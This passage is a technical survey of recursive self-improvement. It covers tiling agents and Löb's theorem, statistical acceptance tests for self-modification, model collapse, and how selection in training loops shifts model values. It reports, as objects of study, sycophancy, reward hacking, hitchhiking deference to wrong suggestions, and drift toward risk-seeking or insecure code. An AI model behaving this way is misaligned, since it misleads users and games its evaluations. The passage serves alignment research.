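One of the two, called parametric polymorphism, adds a symbol $\kappa$ to $T$ that stands for an unspecified whole number. It also adds a limited form of trust:

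$$\text{if } \kappa > 0 \text{ and } T \text{ proves } \varphi(\kappa), \text{ then } \varphi(\kappa-1).$$

Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove that no disaster will happen in the next $\kappa$ days, and its successor, which starts tomorrow, will follow the same rule. The agent can't conclude that all of the successor's $\kappa$ days will be safe, but its limited trust lets it conclude that the first $\kappa-1$ will be. If it also proves that today is safe, it has covered the next $\kappa$ days and can approve the successor. The successor uses the same $T$ and can approve its own successor in the same way, so this can continue without $T$ getting weaker or $\kappa$ getting smaller.

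The agent can prove only that it is safe up to some unspecified date, but someone outside the system can see that the result holds whatever number $\kappa$ stands for and conclude that there will never be a disaster.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered this a partial solution. They extended their methods only crudely to environments that involve chance, and left open how a self-modifying agent should use probabilities to make decisions.

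Another approach is to change the logic. *Paradoxes of rational agency* replaces truth with "assertibility", where a statement is assertible if, roughly, a reasoner has grounds to assert it. A system can then affirm that everything it proves is assertible. Designers would still want to know that the successor's actions are safe, which is a stronger claim than that their safety is assertible.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents whose beliefs are consistent but who don't always know what they know. The logic's basic rule for belief doesn't guarantee that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. Löb's theorem can't be derived in this logic because the first step of its proof needs a guarantee of that kind. The paper presents these agents as human-like, but the description fits a program less well, since a program can record every proof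 it finds.

### The procrastination paradox

Giving an agent unlimited trust in its successors causes a different failure. Suppose the baker wants the oven cleaned at least once, on any day. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will act only after proving that the oven will be cleaned that day or later. Today's agent trusts that proof, so it concludes that the oven will be cleaned even if it does nothing today. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever cleans the oven, and each agent has proved something false.

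In a 2014 paper on self-reference, Fallenstein and Soares showed that simple approaches in their model fail in one of two ways. An agent that trusts its successors too much can put off an important task forever, which is known as the procrastination paradox. If it trusts them too little, it can't justify even an obviously safe rewrite of itself. They discussed partial solutions and argued that the dilemma isn't limited to their model.

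A deadline removes the paradox, because if the oven must be cleaned by day 30, the agent on that day can't leave the job to a successor. Parametric polymorphism has a similar effect without a fixed date. To do nothing today, an agent would have to prove that the oven will be clean within $\kappa$ days, and the proof would have to cover $\kappa = 0$, where the agent's limited trust in its successors doesn't help. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's second construction, an endless series of theories in which each proves the next sound, is vulnerable to the paradox.

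### Trust between successive agents

An agent that reasons probabilistically may not need such proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the paper's terms, an agent's properties "tile" if the agent has no motive to change them over time.

An agent that follows updateless decision theory chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it saw anything. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying gains $45 on average. An ordinary agent that has already seen heads gains nothing by paying, so it refuses. Before the toss, it therefore had a reason to modify itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent would pay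 without being modified, so it has no such reason.

Demski and colleagues prove two main kinds of result, which they describe as mathematical sketches. In the first, the agent chooses its entire policy at once. They assume that the environment responds only to what the agent does, not to how it decides, which rules out offers like the Simpleton Gambit. Then for every policy that includes self-modification, there is one that behaves identically without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that has planned everything in advance doesn't need to trust its later self.

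In the second, the agent chooses one action at a time and knows only that its later choices will follow the same rule. This is closer to the Vingean principle, but it needs stronger assumptions. Each self-modification can change only one later response and can't trigger another modification. The agent must also not underestimate the value of its best later choice, even though it doesn't yet know what that choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

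*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes that last assumption. If the agent's estimate is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, it may prefer a self-modification by up to $\varepsilon$, so the proof doesn't amplify the error. The preference disappears only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, which the result doesn't guarantee.

Nobody has yet proved a comparable theorem for a realistic agent, one that is too small to model its whole environment and must reason about itself as part of that environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the obstacles. Demski and colleagues conjecture that they could handle limited computation by extending a known method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved. They expect some limits on self-modification to remain even then, because an agent that changes itself permanently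 can never observe all the consequences.

Even a theorem for realistic agents would preserve a wrong goal as faithfully as a right one.

### Dividing an error allowance

Without proofs, designers can still limit the total risk of being misled by test results. Suppose they will tolerate a 5% chance that the system ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement. Testing each change at the 5% level isn't enough, because if 100 worthless changes each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%.

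Wu and colleagues divide the allowance unequally. If $\delta$ is the total allowance, the $k$-th test may wrongly accept a change with probability at most

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

These shares never add up to more than $\delta$. Because $\frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}$, the terms in between cancel when the shares are added, and the first $n$ shares come to $\delta\left(1 - \frac{1}{n+1}\right)$. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, even if the errors are related. The same principle underlies the survival formula, in which a lineage can last indefinitely if its risks have a finite sum.

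Smaller allowances require more evidence. The table uses a formula from Wu and colleagues for one simple test. It shows how many tasks both versions would have to attempt for the test to detect a real gain of five percentage points at least 90% of the time.

| Test | Share of a 5% allowance | Tasks that are enough |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.5% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 14,700 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 20,100 |
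| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 25,200 |

The thousandth test needs less than three times as many tasks as the first. The size of the gain matters more, since halving it quadruples the number of tasks. If a lineage's improvements get smaller over time, testing may require too many tasks long before the allowance becomes the main problem.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues build this rule into a procedure. A proposer can use any data to find a promising candidate. The system then freezes the candidate, reserves the next share of the allowance and tests the candidate on freshly drawn examples. A failed test still uses up its share. If the tests are valid and the measure of performance never changes, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every accepted change is a real improvement.

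Unlike a Gödel machine, the system can't rewrite its evaluator. Wu and colleagues keep the tests, the access to test data and the record of the allowance in a protected layer, and any change to that layer needs a separate argument.

In one of their experiments, a program chose settings for calculating integrals. When it accepted changes after a quick check on eight tasks, 76.5% of 2,000 runs adopted at least one harmful change. With the divided allowance, no run adopted a harmful change and the final success rate rose slightly, from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the system needed about nine times as many comparisons. Testing every change at a constant 5% level did just as well with slightly fewer comparisons, so this experiment doesn't show that dividing the allowance helped.

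In simulations with noisier results, dividing the allowance reduced the share of runs with an error from between 3% and 4% to 0.2% or less. Nearly all the errors it prevented involved accepting changes that made no difference. But in the settings with the smallest gains, the system accepted about 0.3 real improvements per run with a divided allowance, compared with 1.3 under the constant level.

Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier. The system accepted a lower learning rate after a gain of 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 draws from a pool of images. On separate images, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The system then trained new candidates from the improved version and rejected the best of them, which scored slightly below its parent. The procedure worked for these two steps, but two steps are too few to measure its error rate. The revised paper no longer counts earlier results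 on another image task and a simulated moon landing as certified improvements, because the statistical bounds in its graphs don't support them.

If the amount of evidence per test is capped, a lineage may run out of improvements it can accept. In one calculation with at most 512 observations per test, the chance of confirming a given real gain fell from 24% on the first test to 5% on the tenth and 1% on the fortieth. Wu and colleagues prove that under such conditions the number of accepted changes is finite with probability 1. The lineage eventually stops changing, as with the descending proof systems, but here designers can delay this by collecting more evidence.

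### Allowing a share of errors

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) uses a less strict standard, which limits the expected share of accepted changes that are harmful. Under this standard, each acceptance makes the next test easier to pass. With a limit of 10% spread evenly over 100 rounds, the first test has an error level of 0.1%, and after nine acceptances the level rises to 1%.

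The method was tested on question answering and programming, with two language models. When the system accepted any candidate that scored higher than the current version, 45.6% of the accepted changes were actually worse. The method reduced this to 2.8% and had the highest average final gain of the methods compared, 24.8 percentage points.

A small share of harmful changes is acceptable when each does a little damage that later changes can repair, but even one in a thousand may be too many if it could ruin the lineage.

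The method can also ignore losses below a chosen tolerance, so many small losses could add up without any one counting as harmful. Wu and colleagues note that earlier research on medical prediction software studied this kind of gradual decline as "bio-creep". Comparing the current system with the seed, the remedy for bugs too small to notice, would help here too.

### When the test measures the wrong thing

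All these statistical guarantees concern the quantity that the test measures, so they would not have protected the bakery from its misleading four-day log. Fewer than 600 random draws from that log would be enough to certify the harmful change from $s = 1/2$ to $s = 1$ on the second test, with 90% probability, and more draws would only make the certificate more convincing.

The chosen examples and scoring rule play the same role here as the axioms in a Gödel machine. Wu and colleagues state that accounting for the allowance can't fix a misspecified objective, contaminated test data or a changed evaluator. Their image certificate covers accuracy on one fixed pool of images, not on new ones.

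Their guarantee doesn't limit the size of rare losses either. Suppose a change adds one point to the score on 99.9% of days and subtracts 500 on the rest. The average gain is about half a point, so with enough data the change should pass a test of the average. Whether the baker would accept it depends on whether the bakery could survive the bad day, and the designers would have to include that in the score before the first test.

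## What happens when a learner trains on its own output?

Statistical tests of a successor need fresh examples of the real task. A learner that runs short of them can train on examples it generates, but its errors then pass to the next generation through the data. Without controls, the usual result is model collapse, in which later generations lose variety and then accuracy.

### Fitting a curve to its own samples

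Suppose the bakery program describes daily sales with a normal distribution, a bell curve defined by its mean and its variance, which measures spread. The program fits the curve to $n$ days of real sales and throws the records away. It then draws sales for $n$ imaginary days from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats.

The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the data most probable. For a normal distribution, this sets the variance to the samples' average squared distance from their own mean. Measured from the true mean, that average would be $\sigma^2$ in expectation, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the curve that produced the samples. But the samples' own mean misses the true mean by a squared distance of $\sigma^2/n$ on average, and measuring from it makes the spread look smaller by exactly that amount. The expected variance of the next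 generation is therefore

$$\sigma^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{n} = \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

With $n = 100$, each generation loses 1%, and after 100 generations about 37% of the variance remains ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$).

The loss of variance affects extreme values most. If real sales average 140 loaves a day with a standard deviation of 10, about one day in 44 sells more than 160. With the same mean and 37% of the variance, only one day in 2,100 does. The mean also drifts, typically by about eight loaves over 100 generations.

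Statisticians often divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which cancels the expected loss of variance. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. This happens because random gains and losses multiply. A 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the original, even though the two changes average to zero. A few lineages with very large variances keep the average up while nearly all the others shrink. With $n = 100$, the median lineage has about 36% of its original variance after 100 generations with the correction, and about 13% without it.

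Suresh and colleagues find that collapse takes roughly $n$ generations, which is a long time if $n$ is in the millions. They also study a model that learns only how often each word occurs. By their formula, a word that occurs once in a large original text has a 63% chance of appearing in the first synthetic text and about a 2% chance of surviving 100 generations. A word that occurs 100 times has about an 86% chance of surviving that long. A word that has disappeared can't come back, because no later generation is trained on it.

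### Three sources of error

All the loss in the bakery example comes from sampling error, which occurs because a finite sample never represents its source perfectly. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) treat sampling error as the main cause of collapse and add two others.

One source of error is limited expressiveness, where the model can't represent the truth however much data it has. If the bakery sells about 100 loaves on weekdays and 200 at weekends, a single bell curve fitted to its daily sales will centre on a number it almost never sells. On its own, though, this error enters only once, because the second generation can represent the first generation's bell curve perfectly.

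The other source of error is imperfect training. Even with unlimited data and a model that could represent the truth, the learning procedure may favour some solutions over others. If this bias is the same in every generation, it can push successive models in the same direction, whereas sampling errors point in random directions.

These errors interact. Shumailov and colleagues note that a more expressive model can help by fitting the true distribution more closely or hurt by fitting the noise more closely.

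### The language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters that Meta had already trained. They trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They then cut that text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. These continuations formed a synthetic dataset as large as the original, and the researchers trained the next generation on it. They ran each version of the experiment five times.

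Shumailov and colleagues measured performance on real text by perplexity, where a score of 34 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. The model scored 115 before training on the Wikipedia text and 34 afterward. In one version of the experiment, later generations trained without the original data. The researchers report that performance worsened by "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which probably means that perplexity rose by that much, since the model trained on real text had scored 34. In the other version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly.

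The decline was easy to see in the models' text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled but relevant remarks on architecture, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The models repeated themselves so much that the researchers tried penalising repetition, but perplexity doubled.

Later generations produced more of the sequences to which the original model assigned high probability, but they also produced some that it would almost never have generated. The models lost rare events and accumulated new mistakes at the same time.

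The models generated text with beam search, which probably contributed to the degradation. Beam search looks for highly probable sequences, so it favours common phrasing even before any sampling error arises. The experiment therefore can't show how fast random sampling alone would have degraded a model of this kind. It also used a small model and discarded most or all of the real data, which few developers would choose to do.

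### Replacing data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if each generation's output joins the existing data instead of replacing it. The bakery's estimate of its average sales shows why this matters. Let $m_i$ be the estimate in generation $i$, and let $e_i$ be the random error in that generation's batch of data. All batches are the same size, and the first is real. If each batch replaces the last, then

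$$m_i = m_{i-1} + e_i,$$

so every error stays in the estimate at full size. If the program keeps everything, the older batches average $m_{i-1}$ and the new one averages $m_{i-1} + e_i$ but makes up only $1/i$ of the data. Then

$$m_i = m_{i-1} + \frac{e_i}{i}.$$

Squaring turns $1/i$ into $1/i^2$, and the sum $1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots$ never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the same limit for linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of inputs. They also consider an intermediate case in which the data are entirely synthetic but dataset size grows in proportion to $i$. The table shows the average squared error as a multiple of the first generation's.

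| Generation | Replace | Replace with growing datasets | Keep everything |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Keeping the data limits how much error later generations can add, but it does not reduce the first generation's error. The term $e_1$ always has a weight of 1, because every synthetic batch inherits it. If the seed starts with a poor sample of reality, all of the resulting error carries over to later generations.

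Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. They trained each generation from scratch. Performance on test stories got worse when model-generated stories replaced the earlier ones, and stayed level or improved when they were added to them. Larger synthetic datasets slowed the decline under replacement but didn't stop it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment tests whether successive models can preserve their starting data, not whether they can preserve human writing in particular.

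For images of faces, accumulating data greatly slowed the decline, but the error still rose, and details such as glasses faded from the generated faces. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention another experiment, with a different model and much less data, in which performance fell quickly even though the data accumulated. They do not explain the discrepancy.

### How much synthetic data is harmless?

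Researchers disagree about this, partly because they define "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to mean error that grows without limit. By that standard, a lineage whose error levels off 64% above the first generation's hasn't collapsed, though its later models are worse than one trained only on the real data.

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that Bertrand and colleagues found training stays stable if the share of synthetic data is small enough. It also reports that Kazdan and colleagues found accumulation can bring in so much synthetic data that the final model does worse than one trained on real data alone. Dohmatob and colleagues make the most pessimistic claim. According to Zhang and colleagues' paper on introspection, they claim that even a tiny share of synthetic data can stop a larger training set from improving the model.

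Suppose, for example, that 1% of the bakery's records come from a generator that overstates sales by ten loaves. The estimated average is then 0.1 loaves too high, however many records there are. With 100 records, this bias matters little because random error is about one loaf. With a million, random error is only 0.01 loaves, so the synthetic records cause nearly all of the remaining error and limit how accurate the estimate can be.

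Adding new real data helps more than reusing old real data. If a tenth of each generation's data is new and real, each generation inherits only nine tenths of its parent's error ($a = 0.9$ in the linear recursion). The average squared error then levels off at about 5.3 times that of a single batch, and a mistake in the seed fades. Reusing a tenth of the original records, as Shumailov and colleagues did, pulls every generation back towards the same sample, including whatever was unusual about it.

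### Filtering synthetic data

Developers usually discard the worst of a model's output before training on the rest, and several recent papers examine what this filtering does over many generations.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a verifier that accepts or rejects each synthetic example. In the paper's linear regression model, the verifier uses $\theta_c$, an estimate of the true parameter $\theta^*$, and accepts examples that lie close enough to what $\theta_c$ predicts. Filtering reduces random error by removing examples with large random deviations, but it also pulls the learner's estimate towards $\theta_c$. One round helps when the reduction in random error outweighs the effect of this pull.

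Yi and colleagues prove that over many rounds the estimate converges to $\theta_c$ from any starting point, as long as the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the limit.

Suppose true sales average 140 loaves, the verifier's figure is 150, and each round moves the program's estimate a fifth of the way toward the verifier's figure. A seed that starts at 100 reaches about 139.5 after seven rounds, so the method would look successful to anyone who stopped there. After 20 rounds, the estimate is 149.4. A seed that starts at exactly 140 gets worse from the first round and also approaches 150.

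Yi and colleagues tested this on an image generator trained on only 500 real handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a verifier kept the most realistic tenth of the generated images. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the best result was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. But the best verifier had also trained on all 60,000, so the generator was indirectly learning from the full dataset. With weaker verifiers, the gains stopped early or reversed.

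They also trained a small language model to summarise news, keeping only the one-eighth of its summaries that best matched human-written ones. The model improved for several rounds and then levelled off, while the same model without filtering stayed near its starting score. Here too, the human summaries added outside information.

The regression model tracks only one estimate, so it can't show how filtering affects variety. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. They consider institutions such as hospitals, each of which can check synthetic records only against its own patients. Such a filter keeps records that look typical locally and discards those that are rare there but common elsewhere.

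Filtering can remove variance much faster than sampling error does. Keeping only the half of a normal distribution closest to its centre leaves 14% of the variance after one round, and less than 0.3% after three if each generation's output replaces the earlier data. Accumulating data doesn't prevent this loss. Qiao and colleagues quote a result that a lineage with no filter and 100 samples per generation retains about 98% of its expected variance indefinitely if it keeps all its data. If it adds only the central half of each generation's output, about 2% is left after 100 generations, even though the real data are still in the pool.

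Qiao and colleagues prove that the variance in such cases falls to zero following a power law, so most of the loss comes early. They propose letting institutions build a shared reference without exchanging raw records, and in their experiments this reduced the loss of variety. The method still requires at least one institution to have records of the rare cases.

### When checking beats generating

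A learner can improve on its own output if it can recognise good answers more reliably than it produces them. *Mind the Gap* (2024) calls this advantage the generation-verification gap. The gap is roughly the gain in average quality from giving more weight to outputs that the verifier scores highly. The generator and the verifier can be the same model.

Let $p$ be the share of a model's answers that are right. Suppose the verifier accepts a right answer with probability $t$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. Among the accepted answers, the odds of being right are

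$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{t}{f}.$$

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and a verifier accepts right answers with probability $t = 0.9$ and wrong ones with probability $f = 0.3$. Then 67% of the accepted answers are right. If each new model matched the accuracy of the accepted answers it was trained on, and the verifier stayed equally good, the next two rounds would raise this share to 86% and then 95%. If $t$ and $f$ are equal, filtering doesn't change the share of right answers, however many answers it rejects.

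The gap is likely to exist where checking an answer is easier than producing one. Most people can confirm a completed sudoku much faster than they can solve one, and a program's tests can show a fault that its author missed. But a model that doesn't know the date of an obscure battle can't check a proposed date any better than it can guess one. The gap also depends on the model producing varied answers. *Mind the Gap* points out that if the model always gives its most likely answer, it has no alternatives to choose between.

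Gains in practice stop sooner than the formula suggests, because some wrong answers are harder to detect than others. Suppose that 40% of answers are right, 55% are wrong in ways the verifier often catches, and 5% are wrong in ways it can't detect, so it accepts them as readily as right ones. Repeated filtering removes the detectable mistakes but leaves one undetectable mistake for every eight right answers. Accuracy levels off at 89%, and undetectable mistakes grow from 5% of all answers to 11%.

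The evidence from language models is consistent with an early limit. Huang and colleagues (2024), cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that models couldn't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and often did worse after revising it. In a 2026 experiment cited by Pu and colleagues, the scores used to accept changes could rise while externally measured correctness fell. These results suggest that the gap can close, or become negative, while a system's own record still shows progress.

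### Does a poor seed matter in the long run?

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) introduced a method in which a model writes answers, judges them, and trains on its own judgements. The model improved at both writing and judging, but the experiment covered only three rounds in a single setting. The answers also grew longer, and judges tend to rate longer answers more highly, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from length.

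Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a theory of what happens over more rounds. In their model, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current version gives it. Each round therefore makes the model more confident in the answers it already favours. Success means that the model gives its own favourite answer a probability above $1-\delta$, for some small $\delta$. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the share of questions on which it fails after $T$ rounds is at most

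$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} + \frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{\left(1+\sqrt{nc}\right)^{(T-1)/2}}\right].$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples per round, and $\kappa_0$ is the average of one divided by the probability that the seed gives its most likely answer, so a low-confidence seed has a large $\kappa_0$. The lowest probability that any version gives its most likely answer to any question is $c$, and $\gamma$ is the smallest difference in log-probability between a most likely answer and the second most likely.

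The second term in the brackets contains $\kappa_0$ and shrinks exponentially with $T$. With $n = 10{,}000$, $c = 0.01$ and $\kappa_0 = 100$, it is 10 after one round, 3 after two and 0.08 after five. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor start. They also prove that no training algorithm can reliably succeed in one round if the seed's confidence is too low.

The theorem assumes that the set of candidate models includes the best solution to each round's training problem, and that $c$ and $\gamma$ stay above zero throughout. The proofs cover finite sets of models and a simple type of linear model. Fu and colleagues leave full-scale language models for later work.

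The bound still depends on the seed, however. By definition, $c$ covers every round including the start, so a seed that is unsure of its answers also makes $c$ small. Therefore $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$, and the term that fades is never larger than the term that stays. In the example, the quantity in brackets falls from 20 to just over 10 and then stops falling. Measuring $c$ only in later rounds would avoid this, but would require showing that an unsure seed becomes confident enough for the bound to be useful.

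A more serious limitation is that the learner can become confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a seed gives "Sydney" a 40% chance of being the capital of Australia and the right answer, Canberra, 35%. If each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, Sydney has more than 98% after five rounds. By the theorem's standard, this is a success. Apart from sampling error, such updates never change the order of the answers, so a seed that slightly preferred Canberra would have ended up just as sure of the right answer.

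The result also doesn't cover an evaluator that is wrong in a constant direction. In Fu and colleagues' model, the reward is always the current version's own confidence, which the theorem never compares with the truth. An evaluator with a fixed bias pushes every generation the same way, like the verifier with the wrong figure of 150 loaves for the bakery's sales. The seed's influence does fade exponentially in that case, but that includes a good seed's accuracy as well as a bad seed's mistakes.

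Suppose the verifier accepts 99% of the wrong answers it previously could not detect, which make up 5% of all wrong answers, but only 90% of the right ones. The ratio of these wrong answers to right ones then grows by 10% each round, and they outnumber the right answers after 22 rounds. If the seed had made a tenth as many of these mistakes, this would have taken 46 rounds.

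## How do a system's values change when it selects its own training data?

A judge that chooses a model's training data can change what the model tends to do as well as how often it is right. Suppose a program writes six baking plans each evening, a judge keeps the two that look most profitable, and the program trains on those. If risky plans tend to look more profitable, the program will take more risks over time without being told to. A value here means any tendency that researchers can score, such as how often a model chooses a gamble over a sure gain.

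### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Let $z$ be a candidate's score on the trait, and let $w$ be its share of the training data divided by its share of the original pool. If a judge keeps two of six candidates, each kept candidate has $w = 3$ and each rejected one has $w = 0$, so $w$ averages 1. Let $d$ be the difference between a candidate's score and the average score of its descendants.

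The next generation's average is then the average of $w(z + d)$. Subtracting the old average $\bar z$ gives

$$\Delta\bar z = \big(\overline{wz} - \bar z\big) + \overline{wd} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z) + \overline{wd}.$$

The expression in brackets is a covariance because $w$ averages 1. It measures selection, the change from keeping some candidates and not others. The last term measures transmission, the change between parents and offspring.

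*A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2023) cautions that applying the Price equation outside evolutionary biology is not always straightforward. Training blends all the kept answers, so a model's new answers have no single parent. Researchers can still calculate each term from group averages. Selection is the kept answers' average minus the whole pool's average, and transmission is the next generation's average minus the kept answers' average.

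Animal breeders use a simpler version, which *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) connects to Price's:

$$R = h^2 S.$$

$S$ is the selection differential, which equals $\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)$. $R$ is the response in the next generation, and $h^2$, the heritability, is the share of the differential that offspring inherit. If a farmer breeds from cows that give ten litres more than the herd's average and $h^2$ is 0.3, their daughters should give three litres more than that average. In a training loop, $h^2$ can stand for the share of the differential that training passes on.

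### One round of selection

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so

$$S = r \times \sigma_z \times \sigma_w.$$

The spread $\sigma_z$ is how much the candidates differ in the trait, and $r$ is the correlation between the trait and the judge's choices. The last factor, $\sigma_w$, is the strength of selection, which is zero if the judge keeps all six candidates, $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ if it keeps two, and 2.24 if it keeps one.

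Suppose the six baking plans score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for risk. Their average is 0.5 and their spread is 0.24. The judge keeps the plans that score 0.4 and 0.9, which average 0.65, so the selection differential is 0.15. The correlation between risk and being kept is 0.45, and the formula gives the same answer: $0.45 \times 0.24 \times 1.41 \approx 0.15$. If training passes on 80% of this differential, the next generation's plans will average 0.62.

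If we use the judge's scores instead of its yes-or-no choices, the strength of selection is the number of standard deviations by which the kept candidates outscore the average. For the best two of six, this is about 0.95 if the scores follow a bell curve. This is close enough to 1 that the trait's spread times its correlation with the score is a good estimate of how much selection shifts the trait, provided the trait rises or falls steadily with the score.

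The formula also shows that selection slows as the answers become more alike. For a yes-or-no trait that a share $p$ of answers have, the spread is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 0.5 when half the answers choose the gamble, 0.22 when 95% do, and zero when all of them do. Model collapse can also stop selection by removing the variety that a judge chooses from.

### A test on two small models

A small project in 2026 tested the rule on language models. Its author completed it in five weeks for a course and reported it on an online forum, so it is a pilot study and needs independent replication.

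The author fine-tuned two models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to seek risks or to favour insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to each prompt. A judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on them. The author then measured the value on separate prompts. For risk, this was the share of answers in which the model chose the risky gamble. For insecure code, the trained model answered three questions about its own coding habits, and the original model rated how insecure those answers were on a scale from 0 to 1.

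The simplest prediction set $h^2$ to 1, so that the next generation's value would equal the average of the kept answers. Its average error over 340 rounds was 0.081, compared with 0.128 for predicting no change. Spread times correlation explained 80% of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the pool.

The author also used measurements from the first round to forecast whole runs. These forecasts missed the final value by 0.118 on average, compared with 0.431 for predicting no change. That baseline is easy to beat, though, because the loop is designed to cause change. The values moved mostly in the early rounds and then levelled off.

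Adding random noise at each step produced simulated runs that varied about as much as the real ones. The ranges meant to contain 80% of the real final values contained 89% of them, so they were slightly too wide.

The author tried two ways of changing a run's course, each in a single experiment. In one run, the answers had become so similar that the value had stopped changing. Adding answers from the original model made the answers varied again, and the judge's preferences began to move the value again. In the other run, the value had climbed almost to its maximum, and replacing the judge with one that always preferred the least risky answer brought it back down.

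The loops were short, and a model's description of its coding habits is weak evidence about the code it would write. The forecasts also assumed that the judge's correlation with the trait stayed the same, but the correlation changed as training changed the answers. In one set of runs that differed only in random seed, this change raised the value in some runs and lowered it in others.

### Traits that nobody selects for

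In the baking example, the judge looked only for profit but also ended up selecting for risk. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) calls this trait hitchhiking and demonstrates it in reinforcement learning, where training makes a model's higher-scoring answers more likely.

In one experiment, a model with half a billion parameters answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions with four options. Each question came with another person's suggestion, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of correct suggestions varied between runs, from 10% to 90%. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the tests. Following a suggestion that is right half the time is better than guessing among four options, so rewarding only correct answers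 still favoured deference.

The Price equation closely matched the measured changes. But Soubki and colleagues calculated $w$ from the model's probabilities before and after each update, so the equation explained changes that had already happened. The forum project's forecast is a harder test because it uses only information available before training.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) proves a related result for a judge that keeps the highest-scoring answer. If higher-scoring answers are more likely to be misaligned, selection makes misalignment more common, and choosing from more candidates strengthens the effect. Selection reduces misalignment if higher-scoring answers are less likely to be misaligned.

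They then tested seven methods that train a model to agree with itself, using 108 models with deliberately installed faults. All seven worsened sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, more often than they reduced it. Two reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a test, in about 80% of runs. However, much of the reduction in such faults also occurred when a model trained on its own answers without any selection. In those cases, the change came from transmission, and the judge's preferences would not have predicted it.

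### Drift from remembered rewards

An agent's behaviour can also shift without any training if the agent keeps a record of what has worked. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied this with mathematics problems in *Alignment Tipping Process*. An agent lost 0.7 units for using a coding tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. It gained 1.2 units for a correct answer on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using on a hard problem if it raised the chance of success by more than ten percentage points.

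The researchers had trained two versions of the model Qwen3-4B, one with DPO and one with GRPO, to use the tool when appropriate. They gave each version a growing history of easy problems, up to five rounds, and tested it on hard ones. The table shows percentages on the hard problems.

| Model | Tool use: start | Tool use: round 5 | Accuracy: start | Accuracy: round 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 | 24.8 | 54.8 | 50.3 |
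| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2 | 28.7 | 62.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3 | 17.2 | 59.2 | 45.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6 | 47.1 | 32.5 | 25.5 |

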